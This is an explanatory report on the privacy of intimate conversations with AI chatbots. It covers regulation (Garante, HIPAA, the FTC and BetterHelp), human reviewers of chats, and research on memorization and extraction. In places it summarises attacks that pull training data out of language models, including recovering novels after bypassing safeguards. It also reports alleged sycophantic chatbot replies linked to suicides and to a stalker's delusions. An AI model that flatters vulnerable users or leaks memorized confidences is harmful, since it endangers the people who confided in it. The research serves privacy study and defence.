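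The smaller app Chai reserves very broad rights. The Mozilla Foundation, which reviews products for privacy, found that Chai's terms let the company make derivative works from users' contributions and pass its rights on to others. Mozilla took this to mean that Chai can do what it likes with people's chats. The wording resembles the standard licences of websites where people post photos or reviews for the public, but sexual role-play with a chatbot is much more private.

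In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In May 2025, it announced a €5 million fine. It found that, as of February 2, 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no way to check users' ages.

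EU law requires a legal basis, meaning a recognised justification such as consent or a contract, for any use of personal data, and it has stricter requirements for data about health or sex life. Luka had not established a legal basis for using the conversations at all, which is a more basic failure than a badly designed consent screen.

But in fining Luka, the Garante did not decide whether the company may train on its users' chats. It opened a separate inquiry into that, asking Luka what data it used to develop and train the model behind Replika, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it anonymized the data or replaced identifying details with codes. The decision to fine Luka does not answer these questions. It also describes the app as it was in early 2023, so it is poor evidence of Luka's practices today.

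### Why US health privacy law usually does not apply

The main health privacy law in the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies based on who holds the information, not how sensitive it is. It covers health plans, clearinghouses that process health claims, healthcare providers that send standard transactions such as insurance claims electronically, and companies that handle patient data on behalf of any of these.

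HIPAA does not normally cover companion apps. If a man tells his psychiatrist that he has stopped taking his medication, HIPAA usually limits what the psychiatrist may do with that information, but it does not apply if he tells a psychiatrist character on a companion app, even one that claims to hold a licence. HIPAA could apply if his hospital or health plan supplied the chatbot, because the developer might then be handling patient data for the hospital or plan.

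The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, fills part of this gap because it can act against companies that break their privacy promises, whether or not HIPAA covers them. Its best-known therapy case concerned BetterHelp, which connects people with human therapists online. People who signed up answered a questionnaire about matters such as depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and BetterHelp assured them that it would keep their answers private. According to the FTC, the company then gave email addresses, IP addresses and some questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. It also showed a HIPAA seal on its website, although no government agency had found that the company complied with HIPAA.

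An FTC order finalized in July 2023 required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million, mostly for refunds. It banned the company from sharing health data for advertising and required it to get people's express consent before disclosing personal data to outsiders for other purposes. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent under the order. This standard is much stricter than the one most chatbot providers apply to training.

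The order does not directly cover training, however, because the case was about giving data to advertisers. The consent requirement applies to disclosure, so it would not by itself stop BetterHelp from training a model on its own data, though the company may not mislead people about how it uses their information. The order binds only BetterHelp, but other companies can see from it what the FTC considers deceptive. A therapist character that falsely promises confidentiality looks at least somewhat similar to what BetterHelp did. The main difference is that BetterHelp made its promises itself, whereas Character.AI could argue that its characters do not speak for the company.

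### Chatbots trained on therapy sessions

HIPAA does cover many companies that offer therapy with human clinicians, and some of them now build chatbots too. Yesil Science's *AI Chatbots Are Training on Real Therapy Sessions* (August 2026) described virtual mental health platforms that were training their own models on "curated clinician dialogues and synthetic data". It names one company, Lyra Health, which provides therapy mainly as an employee benefit, and says Lyra uses curated therapy transcripts. It does not explain what any patient agreed to.

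The headline may be stronger than the text supports. A "clinician dialogue" could be a recording of a patient's session or a conversation that two clinicians acted out to produce training data. Synthetic data is text that a model or a person invents, so no patient has to disclose anything unless the model was trained on real sessions. These differences matter more than the word "real", and one short summary is not enough to tell which kind of data Lyra or any other platform uses.

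If a platform does use real sessions, HIPAA would not necessarily require it to ask the patients. The law allows a provider to de-identify records, either by removing 18 kinds of identifiers, such as names and most dates, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPAA then no longer applies to the de-identified text, and the provider can sell it or train a chatbot on it without the patient's permission, even if the patient saw a licensed therapist and her original records are fully protected.

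There is a reasonable case for such training, because a model that learns from skilled therapists may respond better to a suicidal user than one that learned mainly from internet forums. Clinicians could also choose examples in which the therapist challenged a patient instead of flattering him, which users might not reward with a thumbs-up. But a company that values these sessions so highly could also ask patients for permission to use them. Patients already sign forms when they start therapy, so adding a separate question about training would take little effort. The question would work better after a few sessions, when patients know what they have disclosed.

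### Crisis Text Line and Loris

De-identification was also the main defence in the earliest prominent dispute of this kind. Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress, many of them suicidal. In 2018 it launched a commercial offshoot, Loris, which sold software to help customer service staff handle difficult conversations. Crisis Text Line gave Loris access to de-identified crisis conversations to help develop the software. The nonprofit held a stake in Loris, which had promised it a share of revenue, and for a time the two had the same chief executive. Politico brought the arrangement to wide attention in January 2022.

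The texters had formally agreed. When someone first wrote in, an automatic reply linked to the terms of service, which disclosed that the organization might share data, and continuing the conversation counted as accepting the terms. But the people reading that message had often just decided to ask a stranger for help instead of harming themselves. People in that state are poorly placed to study a legal document and have little freedom to refuse its terms.

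In its defense, Crisis Text Line said that it had removed names and other identifying details, that it had been open about its relationship with Loris, and that the revenue would support a free service that saves lives. It also argued that the software would spread more empathetic ways of talking. The funding argument deserves some weight, because a crisis line needs money to keep operating.

None of this satisfied the critics, who included former volunteers and privacy researchers. They objected that people had confided in a charity to stay alive, and that a company was using their words to improve customer service. Few of the critics had evidence that anyone could identify a texter, but de-identification does not answer their objection, because it protects people from exposure without giving them a say in how others use their words.

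Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, called for the sharing to stop. Within days of the Politico story, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. No court or regulator had ruled against the arrangement. danah boyd, a technology researcher on the charity's board who had voted for it, wrote that she would not have voted for it if she had known what she had since learned.

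Crisis Text Line had good reason to end the sharing quickly because it depended on the trust of donors, volunteers and texters, which the news story threatened. A bankrupt companion app company has much less reason to yield to public criticism, since its creditors want the best price for its assets.

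## Who reads intimate conversations before they are used?

A model can learn to predict the words of a conversation without anyone reading it, but to learn which replies are good, it needs feedback on their quality. The cheap sources of feedback have faults. Users tend to click thumbs-up on replies that please them, and a language model used as a judge can share the weaknesses of the model it is judging. Providers therefore pay people to read conversations and grade the replies. They can use the grades to train a reward model or to check whether a new version of the chatbot is better than the old one.

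Contractors do much of this reading. Nieman Lab describes Outlier, a platform that Scale AI launched in 2023 and whose customers include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Its remote workers are paid hourly to label training data, write test prompts and grade answers for accuracy and grammar. Many such tasks involve no real user, but some do. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay about television workers who now train AI, the writer's first task was to read a user's conversation with a major chatbot, compare the replies with a "bible" of rules, score them from 1 to 5 and justify the score. Users had asked whether they were lovable and whether their feelings were justified.

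### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation published by the news site 404 Media on September 14, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticize the replies. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the users' prompts. The reviewers can receive whole conversations, some of which contain sensitive personal information.

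The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it first tries to remove personal information with a model called Privacy Filter. The company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. OpenAI also warns on its page for Privacy Filter that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) likewise reports that details slip through especially in shorter sessions.

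Constantin reports that reviewers can also see a summary of "user memories" above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. Tech Times UK also lists hobbies and other background. ChatGPT's memory feature can therefore carry a disclosure from one conversation into the review of another. If the new mother in the earlier example later asked for a soup recipe, the summary shown to a reviewer of that chat might mention the baby or her low mood.

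Reviewers mostly grade ChatGPT's manner. They check whether it answered the prompt, and they look for sycophancy, condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". They flag obvious mistakes but otherwise do not grade accuracy. The guidelines also forbid the chatbot from presenting itself as human. It may write that it found some information, but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". One reviewer called the job "very rote" and complained that the rules keep changing and often contradict one another, which makes the grades less reliable.

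Somewhat awkwardly, OpenAI is having people read intimate conversations partly to make ChatGPT less like a confidant. Zhan and colleagues found that empathy and shared personal stories were among the most effective ways for a chatbot to draw out private information, so users may tell ChatGPT less about depression if it stops claiming to know what depression is like. Making ChatGPT less like a confidant is a decent reason to read the conversations, but it doesn't settle whether the users would have agreed to this reading. According to Tech Times UK, people routinely ask ChatGPT to keep their secrets.

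When Cox asked whether users know that humans read their chats, a person who works with the prompts said "No" and doubted that users would imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing them. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users this. OpenAI did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. OpenAI's policy does say that a limited number of authorized staff and trusted service providers may access content to improve its models, under confidentiality requirements.

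Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that Anthropic removes account identifiers before review, and that the practice applies to users who switch the relevant setting on. However, the setting was already on when existing users first saw it.

### The proposed class action

On Wednesday of the same week, two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations are, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. The suit is a proposed class action, so a judge would have to certify the class before the two could represent anyone else. It is less than three months old, and its claims, including the figure of millions, are still allegations.

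OpenAI would probably answer as it did in a different privacy suit. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August the company argued that the plaintiff had consented to its terms of use and privacy policy, which "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties.

The same argument would apply fairly well to Project Lily, since a contractor who grades replies would ordinarily count as a service provider. The claim that nobody disclosed the practice therefore looks weak, but the claim that OpenAI misled people is stronger. Several hundred reviewers is literally "a limited number", but few readers of that phrase would picture so many people reading conversations all day. The plaintiffs might have an easier argument in the EU, where companies must tell people, when collecting their data, who will receive it.

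### Meta, xAI and Google

In August 2025, Business Insider interviewed four contractors who had reviewed conversations with Meta's AI through the platforms Outlier and Alignerr. They had read chats in which users treated the chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner, and had seen names, phone numbers, email addresses, selfies and explicit photos. Some said that unredacted personal details were more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other technology companies. Meta replied that it limits the personal information contractors see and instructs them on how to handle any they encounter.

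The following month, Business Insider reported on its interviews with more than 30 current and former workers at xAI, whose chatbot Grok has modes designed for sexual conversation. Twelve said they had encountered sexually explicit material, including users' requests for sexual content involving children. Some had transcribed people's spoken conversations with Grok, many of them sexual, and one compared this to eavesdropping.

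Both reports rely mainly on what workers said, whereas Cox had documents and prompts. Taken at face value, they suggest that OpenAI removes more than Meta did in 2025. They also suggest that how much a stranger learns depends heavily on the product, since a company that samples conversations from its sexual role-play product should expect reviewers to read sexual role-play.

Google tells users about reviewers more directly. Gemini displays a line saying that humans review some saved chats, and Google asks people not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. The main advantage is timing, because someone who sees the line before typing can still open a temporary chat, while a help page mostly reaches people who already suspect that someone is reading. But regular users probably stop noticing a permanent line after a week or so, and it does not include how likely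 a review is.

### Being read, being recognized, and doing the reading

A user may object to a stranger reading her conversation even if the stranger never learns who she is. Plenty of people would not mind, much as they accept that a medical secretary types up their doctor's letters. But patients know that medical secretaries exist, and *I Work in Hollywood* questions whether users knew they had opted in to sharing their "private agonies as training data". A reviewer who finds the work rote will probably soon forget any given conversation, which makes the intrusion smaller but does not mean the user agreed to it.

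Recognition is rarer but can do far more damage, for instance if the reader is a colleague or a violent former partner. As a rough estimate, suppose that users and reviewers were all random American adults, and that each user had 500 acquaintances who would recognize her story without a name. With about 260 million adults in the country, the chance that one reviewer reading one conversation would recognize the user would be around 1 in 520,000. That is negligible for any single user, but across five million reviewed conversations it would happen about ten times.

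Deliberate searching is probably the bigger risk. A reviewer who sees an unusual job title, a town and a child's diagnosis may need only a few minutes to find the person. Confidentiality rules forbid this, but they depend on hundreds of people obeying them. 404 Media's Project Lily story exists because someone broke such rules and leaked material that included real users' conversations. The source may have had excellent reasons, and a journalist is a fairly safe recipient, but someone with worse motives could have copied the same text.

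The reviewers can suffer too. In the best-known case, before ChatGPT's release, Kenyan workers for the contractor Sama labelled disturbing passages so that OpenAI could train a content filter. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health* summarizes a *Time* investigation in which workers said they read 150 to 250 such passages a day for $1.32 to $2 an hour, and some described the work as torture. Counselling was reportedly available but inadequate. Sama disputed the workload, putting it at around 70 passages a shift.

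Those passages did not come from ChatGPT conversations, so the case shows how reading disturbing text can affect people but is not evidence about users' privacy. Project Lily's reviewers reportedly earn more than $50 an hour, and most of the chats they read are presumably dull. Conditions elsewhere vary. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, describes lower pay rates for overtime. Bad conditions are also a privacy problem, because a company that treats its reviewers as disposable has less reason to expect discretion from them.

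### Could volunteers or invented conversations do the job?

Providers can defend human review as a protection for vulnerable users. Several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model known for its sycophancy, contributed to users' suicides. If a chatbot agrees with a man that his family would be better off without him, he may well give the reply a thumbs-up. A competent reviewer would mark the reply as a serious failure, and enough such marks can train the next model to avoid similar replies. On this view, excluding intimate conversations from review would leave the most dangerous replies unexamined.

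The argument supports some human review, but it only partly applies to Project Lily. According to Tech Times UK, the project is entirely separate from the teams that look for threats of harm and self-harm, so OpenAI could end it without ending its emergency monitoring. Human review also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI's safety team reviewed her stalker's account after an automated flag. The account contained a chat titled "Violence list expansion" and logs naming people he was targeting. She says the company neither warned those people nor suspended his access.

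Much of what Lily's reviewers check doesn't seem to require real confessions. A contractor can spot emojis, condescension or an invented career as a chef just as well in a conversation about cooking. OpenAI could use classifiers like those from its study with the MIT Media Lab to keep intimate chats away from reviewers who are only grading style. The classifiers would miss some, but those reviewers would read far fewer people's intimate chats.

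Sycophancy is harder, because it does the most harm in intimate conversations. Invented conversations could meet part of the need, and OpenAI already buys them in bulk for other subjects. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) describes a project called Stagecraft, in which 3,000 to 4,000 freelance specialists invent a persona, set goals and write prompts that simulate tasks in jobs such as farming and commercial flying. Each submission goes through three reviews. Stagecraft's workforce is several times the size of the one reported for Project Lily, so cost alone can't explain why nobody buys invented conversations about grief or divorce.

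Invented conversations are hard to make realistic. A freelancer playing a depressed mother will write what she thinks a depressed mother would write, and will probably stop after an hour. She is unlikely to come back every night for three weeks, repeating herself, until the chatbot begins to agree with everything. Transluce found it useful to base its simulated users on insights from real ChatGPT and Claude conversations, which suggests that invented conversations work better when they draw partly on real ones.

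Volunteers could supply enough of that material. If 500 reviewers each graded 50 conversations a day for 250 days, they would get through 6.25 million a year. Cox cites a count of about 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. If one in a thousand of them agreed to let people read some of their chats, the reviewers would need about seven conversations from each volunteer.

Volunteers would not be typical users, and the most ashamed would be the least likely to agree. This is a serious problem for estimating how often ChatGPT fails, but less of one for finding the failures, since a few clear examples can show that a fault exists. Still, a fault that appears only when users disclose things no volunteer would share could stay hidden. To find such faults, a provider could still argue for reading conversations without specific permission, if software narrowed them down first and a few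 trained clinicians did the reading instead of hundreds of contractors.

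## Can a trained model repeat what a user confided?

After filtering and rating a conversation, a provider may train a model on it, and millions of strangers then use that model. The new mother in the earlier example might not mind that a contractor read her message, but still be horrified if the chatbot repeated it to one of her colleagues at St Anne's. The chance of this depends on how much of a single text a model stores and how easily someone else can extract it.

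### Why a text predictor stores text

Much of a model's improvement in training comes from learning general patterns. A model that has learned ordinary English and some facts about babies can predict a good deal of a mother's message about sleepless nights without storing any particular message. But no general pattern predicts that her husband is called Mark, or that her phone number ends in 417. The model can predict such details better only by storing them, and this improves its training score in the same way as learning grammar does.

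In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed that even a very small model can repeat a private detail from its training data. They added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a network with about 600,000 parameters (weights) on the text. The network was much too small to store the whole dataset, but it completed the number when the researchers supplied the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits.

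The network memorized the number while it was still getting better at predicting new text, so the cause was not training for too long, the usual explanation for memorization. Stopping the training earlier therefore did not solve the problem. Only differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a model, removed the effect completely, and it made the model somewhat less useful.

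### Three terms

*Memorization* is hard to define, because a model can output a sentence that it never stored, just as it can add two numbers without having seen the sum before. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. For a text $x$, the amount memorized, in bits, is roughly

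$$\log_2 \frac{\max\{p_\theta(x),\ p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability from the trained model and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability from the reference model. If the reference model gives the woman's message a probability of $2^{-600}$ and the trained model gives it $2^{-590}$, the trained model has memorized 10 bits of it. That is far too little to reproduce the message.

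*Extraction* means getting a model to output text that it memorized. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. Researchers take 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) of known training text, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly. This test can overstate memorization, so a claim of extraction also needs a comparison with unseen text. When Morris's team trained models on a large dataset without duplicates, the models completed passages from the training data about as often as passages they had never seen.

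*Membership inference* means working out whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest method sets a threshold $\tau$ and guesses that $x$ was in the data if

$$-\log p_\theta(x) < \tau$$

in other words, if the text surprises the model unusually little. The attacker has to possess the text already, so a success does not reveal its words. But the fact that it was in the data can itself be a secret. If a clinic fine-tuned a model only on messages from people in treatment for addiction, anyone who showed that a man's message was in the set would also have shown that he was in treatment. All this differs from attribute inference, which means deducing something the person never stated and which, as Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, point out, can happen in ordinary conversation without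 any memorization.

### Measuring how exposed a planted secret is

To test a model before release, Carlini's team planted made-up secrets, called canaries, in the training data. They then checked how highly the trained model ranked the true secret among all the secrets it could have been:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of possible secrets, and the rank is the true secret's position when they are sorted from most to least likely under the model.

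A random nine-digit number has $10^9$ possible values, and $\log_2 10^9$ is about 29.9. If the true number ranks first, the second term is zero and the exposure is 29.9, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, the second term is about 10 and the exposure is 19.9. An attacker who tried the candidates in the model's order would then need 1,000 guesses, versus an average of 500 million without the model. If the model stored nothing, the number would typically rank about halfway down the list, for an exposure of 1.

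A model may not output a secret in ordinary use even when the secret's exposure is high. In one of the team's experiments, the planted number ranked first out of a billion, but the most likely next digit after the opening words was still wrong. An ordinary user would probably not have stumbled on the number, but a patient attacker could have found it.

The exposure measure suits phone numbers better than intimate facts. The question of whether a man has HIV has only two possible answers, so exposure can't exceed 1 bit even if the model has stored the answer perfectly. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a secret with only a few dozen possible values may be less of a concern, because anyone could guess it. That is reasonable for a short code, but confirming someone's diagnosis does damage even if it was easy to guess.

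The team's test of Smart Compose is the closest of these experiments to training on private chats. Google trained Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, on the personal emails of millions of people. The researchers inserted random phrases among about a billion sequences, repeating each phrase between one and 10,000 times. The model showed no sign of memorizing a phrase that appeared once. Even 10,000 copies raised a phrase's exposure only to about 10, which put it in roughly the top thousandth of the possibilities, and the team's methods still could not extract it.

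By contrast, in a translation model trained on only 100,000 sentence pairs, planting a secret once made it about 1,000 times more likely than chance, and the model fully memorized it after four copies. A secret is safer in a huge dataset, partly because training passes over it fewer times. But Smart Compose had only millions of parameters, while large chatbots have hundreds of billions.

### From GPT-2 to whole novels

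Researchers soon showed that extraction also worked on larger models, including one in public use. In 2021 Carlini and another group of colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2023 researchers had linked verbatim recovery to the model's size, how often a text is repeated in the data and how much of the original passage the attacker supplies. That year another team got ChatGPT to output training text word for word, using an attack that Ahmed and colleagues describe as simple. ChatGPT's safety training had made such output less likely in normal use but had not removed the text from the weights.

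In August and September 2025, Ahmed's team went further and tried to recover whole books from four commercial models. They supplied a short opening and kept asking for more, counting only long, nearly exact stretches of text. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards first for Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the study shows that a commercial chatbot with working safeguards can hold hundreds of pages of a particular text.

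A chatbot that can recite passages from Harry Potter may not be able to recite a user's confession just as well. Harry Potter is among the most copied and quoted books in the world, and the team chose mainly books that earlier work had found to be heavily memorized. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Christakis adds that an attacker can start extracting a novel from its published first sentence, but usually has no such starting point for a stranger's chat.

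### How much room a model has for one confession

Morris and colleagues measured how much models can memorize by training small ones on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data the researchers added. With real text, the models memorized less per passage as the dataset grew.

These results give a rough ceiling on how much a model can memorize. One model mentioned in the paper has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could hold about 29 billion bits. If the woman's message and the reply come to 200 tokens, and storing them exactly takes 600 bits on top of general knowledge of English, the model would have room for 48 million passages of that length out of the 75 billion in its training data, or about one in 1,600. Even that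 assumes it stored nothing else.

The ceiling is much less reassuring for the largest models. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, could store at most about one passage in 19 if trained on the same amount of text. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a lower storage estimate of 0.78 bits per parameter, based on models trained on random labels, which would reduce both ceilings to less than a quarter of their size. Both estimates are based on what small models stored, so large ones could behave differently.

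In practice, texts that appear thousands of times in the training data, such as licence agreements, song lyrics and famous novels, take up more of a model's storage than a message that appears once. The chance that the model stores such a message in full is therefore probably far below the ceiling.

### Telling whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is also hard, as we would expect if models barely store the average passage. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest known attacks. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of text, so that about half of the models are trained on any given passage. The attacker then checks whether the target model responds to the passage more like the models trained on it or more like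 the others.

The team trained over 4,000 such models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They scored the attack by the chance that it rates a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score stayed below 0.7 for models trained with a single pass through a typical amount of data, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. The attack worked better when training repeated the text. For a model with 44 million parameters, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the team used half as much text and went through it twice.

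An outsider would need a large share of ChatGPT's training data and an enormous computing budget to run this attack on it. Even a fairly accurate attack produces many false alarms when most candidate texts were never in the training data. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 was in the data, and the attack catches half of those that were and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about 5% of the flagged texts would have been in the data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the precision of the attack Hayes's team used, meaning the share of flagged items that were in the training data, falls from near-perfect to substantially lower levels for models that generalize well.

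These averages can hide individuals who are much more exposed. Hayes and colleagues found that passages used late in training tended to be at greater risk. They also found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, so a provider can't rely on a test for one to detect the other.

### Fine-tuning on small sets

This reassurance depends mostly on the size of the pretraining data. A company may fine-tune a model on a few thousand examples, so each one affects the model much more.

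Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI studied this stage by planting secrets in fine-tuning data for openly available models. In one experiment they used about 10,000 queries from bank customers. Each planted record had a target reply that included a random four-digit code. The customer's message also contained the code in some records and a placeholder in others. After fine-tuning, the researchers hid the code and checked whether the model could recall it from the rest of the record.

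Median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances when the code had been visible in the message, but it reached its maximum of 13.3 by 16 appearances when the code had been missing. Training does little to make a model store a detail that it can copy from the message in front of it.

This makes sympathetic replies that echo the woman's disclosure seem less risky, because the model can learn to copy her words from her message. A detail that appears only in the reply is more dangerous. A filter could cause this by deleting "Oliver" from her message but not from the chatbot's reply. Chat memory could also cause it, if the chatbot took the baby's name from a saved note and the provider left that note out of the training example. The OpenAI team did not test either situation, but both resemble their high-risk condition.

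These results are hard to turn into a safe number of repetitions. For one small model, moving eight appearances of a code from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised its median exposure from 3.3 to 6.8. In another experiment, the effect reversed when the researchers gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. Codes that appeared only two or four times also became more exposed when other planted codes appeared more often. A provider could therefore plant secrets, find almost no exposure and declare its model safe, when a different test would have found a lot. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that their figures do not measure the risk for real private records, and that facts about a person may behave differently from codes.

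Leaving user messages out of the prediction targets does not rule out memorization either. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) shows that models can memorize personal details that appear only in the inputs and are irrelevant to the task.

*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) describes an experiment closer to real conversations. It concerns chatbots that companies fine-tune for a particular job and that keep a structured record of what the customer has said. When the attacker had no information about a particular dialogue, up to 67% of the single values that the best attack produced, such as names, were in the training data. For complete records, the highest figure was 26%.

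In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details. They then tried to recover a named person's email address, city or date of birth. The simulated attacker always knew the person's name, and in some versions also knew the symptoms, the legal dispute or the whole conversation with the personal details removed. Even a little of this context could substantially improve the attack.

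That finding makes a former husband a more likely attacker than a stranger, who has nothing to start from. The former husband knows the names, the hospital and roughly what she would have written. He would still need the probability the model gives to each word, which a consumer chatbot does not normally display. He already has her date of birth, and is more likely to want to know what she said about him, which is not what the researchers looked for.

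### Later training can bring old secrets back

Reinforcement learning can make it easier to extract private data that a model has already memorized, even though it does not train the model to predict the user's words. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used three models that had memorized some employees' email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from a bankrupt energy company. They used reinforcement learning to train the models to answer about 1,000 harmless factual questions, none of which involved an email address, and then asked for 200 addresses that nobody could have guessed from the person's name.

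Within ten attempts at each, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 15.5% of the addresses before this training and 37.0% after it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went from 0.5% to 5.0%. Neither model produced any of the 100 fictitious addresses that the researchers used as a check, so the gains came from recall rather than luckier guessing. DeepSeek-V3.1 also refused just as often as before, so a developer who monitored only refusals would not have noticed the change.

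The Enron emails have been public for years and probably appear in many copies, so these percentages do not carry over to private chats. The experiment still weakens a common reassurance, that a provider has tested its model and found that it does not reveal users' details. If the provider then trains the model further on unrelated data, the test is little evidence of what the released model will reveal.

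Models can also memorize things that were never true. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning substantially increased models' recall of false facts they had made up during that training. If a provider used the woman's message as a practice prompt, the chatbot might invent a detail about her marriage and later repeat it. Anyone who saw the output could mistake the detail for something she had confided.

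### The risk for someone who confides once

If the woman confides in one chat and the provider uses it only in a large general training run, the chance that another user will read her words is very small. Her message is unique, it may appear only once in training, and a stranger has no reason to type anything that would make the model repeat it. Even if a fragment emerged, it would do her little harm unless it came with details that could identify her. None of the experiments used real confessions, so any precise probability would be a guess.

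The risk grows if she returns every night for months. Deduplication software reduces memorization by removing repeated text from the training data, but it mainly catches identical or nearly identical passages. She would describe the same husband, baby and ward in new words each time, so the software would keep every version. Sixty such conversations would be a tiny share of trillions of tokens, but they would be about one in every 167 in a set of 10,000 conversations picked to improve answers about postnatal depression. The people who confide most are therefore the most exposed, and a provider building such a set would also be most likely to select their conversations.

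The risk that a chatbot will repeat what a user confided depends on whether the provider fine-tunes it on small sets of intimate conversations, how many times the provider trains on each one, and how many come from the same person. Companion apps deserve the most suspicion because so much of their data is intimate.

### Has a chatbot ever done this?

Christakis wrote in March 2026 that publicly documented cases of mainstream chatbots harmfully repeating identifiable private chats "appear limited", but noted that no provider strictly guarantees that it won't happen. Christakis also asked five chatbots about the risk of a user's unpublished ideas reaching other people. All five first called the risk very low or negligible, then said it was not zero. These answers are poor evidence either way, because a chatbot has no special access to what its weights contain.

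The nearest thing to a documented case is probably Lee Luda, a South Korean companion chatbot that Scatter Lab built from private messages people had submitted to another of the company's apps. In January 2021, users reported that the chatbot was producing what looked like real people's names and addresses, and the company withdrew it. But Lee Luda reportedly chose its replies from a database of real messages. If so, it was copying private text from that database, and the case shows little about whether a model memorizes such text in its weights.

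Popular chatbots probably don't often give out other users' names and phone numbers in ordinary use. If they did, some of their hundreds of millions of users would have noticed and posted screenshots, but there are few clear cases.

Rarer or less obvious leakage could easily go unnoticed. A user who received the woman's story without a surname would assume the chatbot had made it up. Around half a million people might have to read the leaked story before one of them knew whose it was, by the rough estimate used earlier for human reviewers. The woman would almost certainly never see it. Someone who extracted private chats for blackmail would want to keep the method secret.

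Confirming a case would also require help from the provider, which has little incentive to publish the answer. If a model gives a stranger text that matches a real conversation, the match might be a coincidence, especially if the story is common. Ruling that out means finding the conversation in the training data and showing that a similar model trained without it does not produce the same text, which only the provider can do.

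### Leaks that do not come from the model

People who find a private chat in public may mistakenly blame training. In a data breach, an intruder copies conversations from the provider's servers. A software bug can show one user's history to another. If someone shares a chat through a public link, a search engine may list the page. In each case the text comes from a stored record, so it is usually complete and exact, and it may include a name or email address. Text that a model has memorized is more likely to come out in fragments, with errors and without details that identify the user.

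Data breaches and leaks from a trained model also need different remedies. Deleting a chat protects it from later breaches once the provider has actually erased it, but a model already trained on the chat may still repeat it. Opting out of training doesn't stop an intruder from stealing stored chats.

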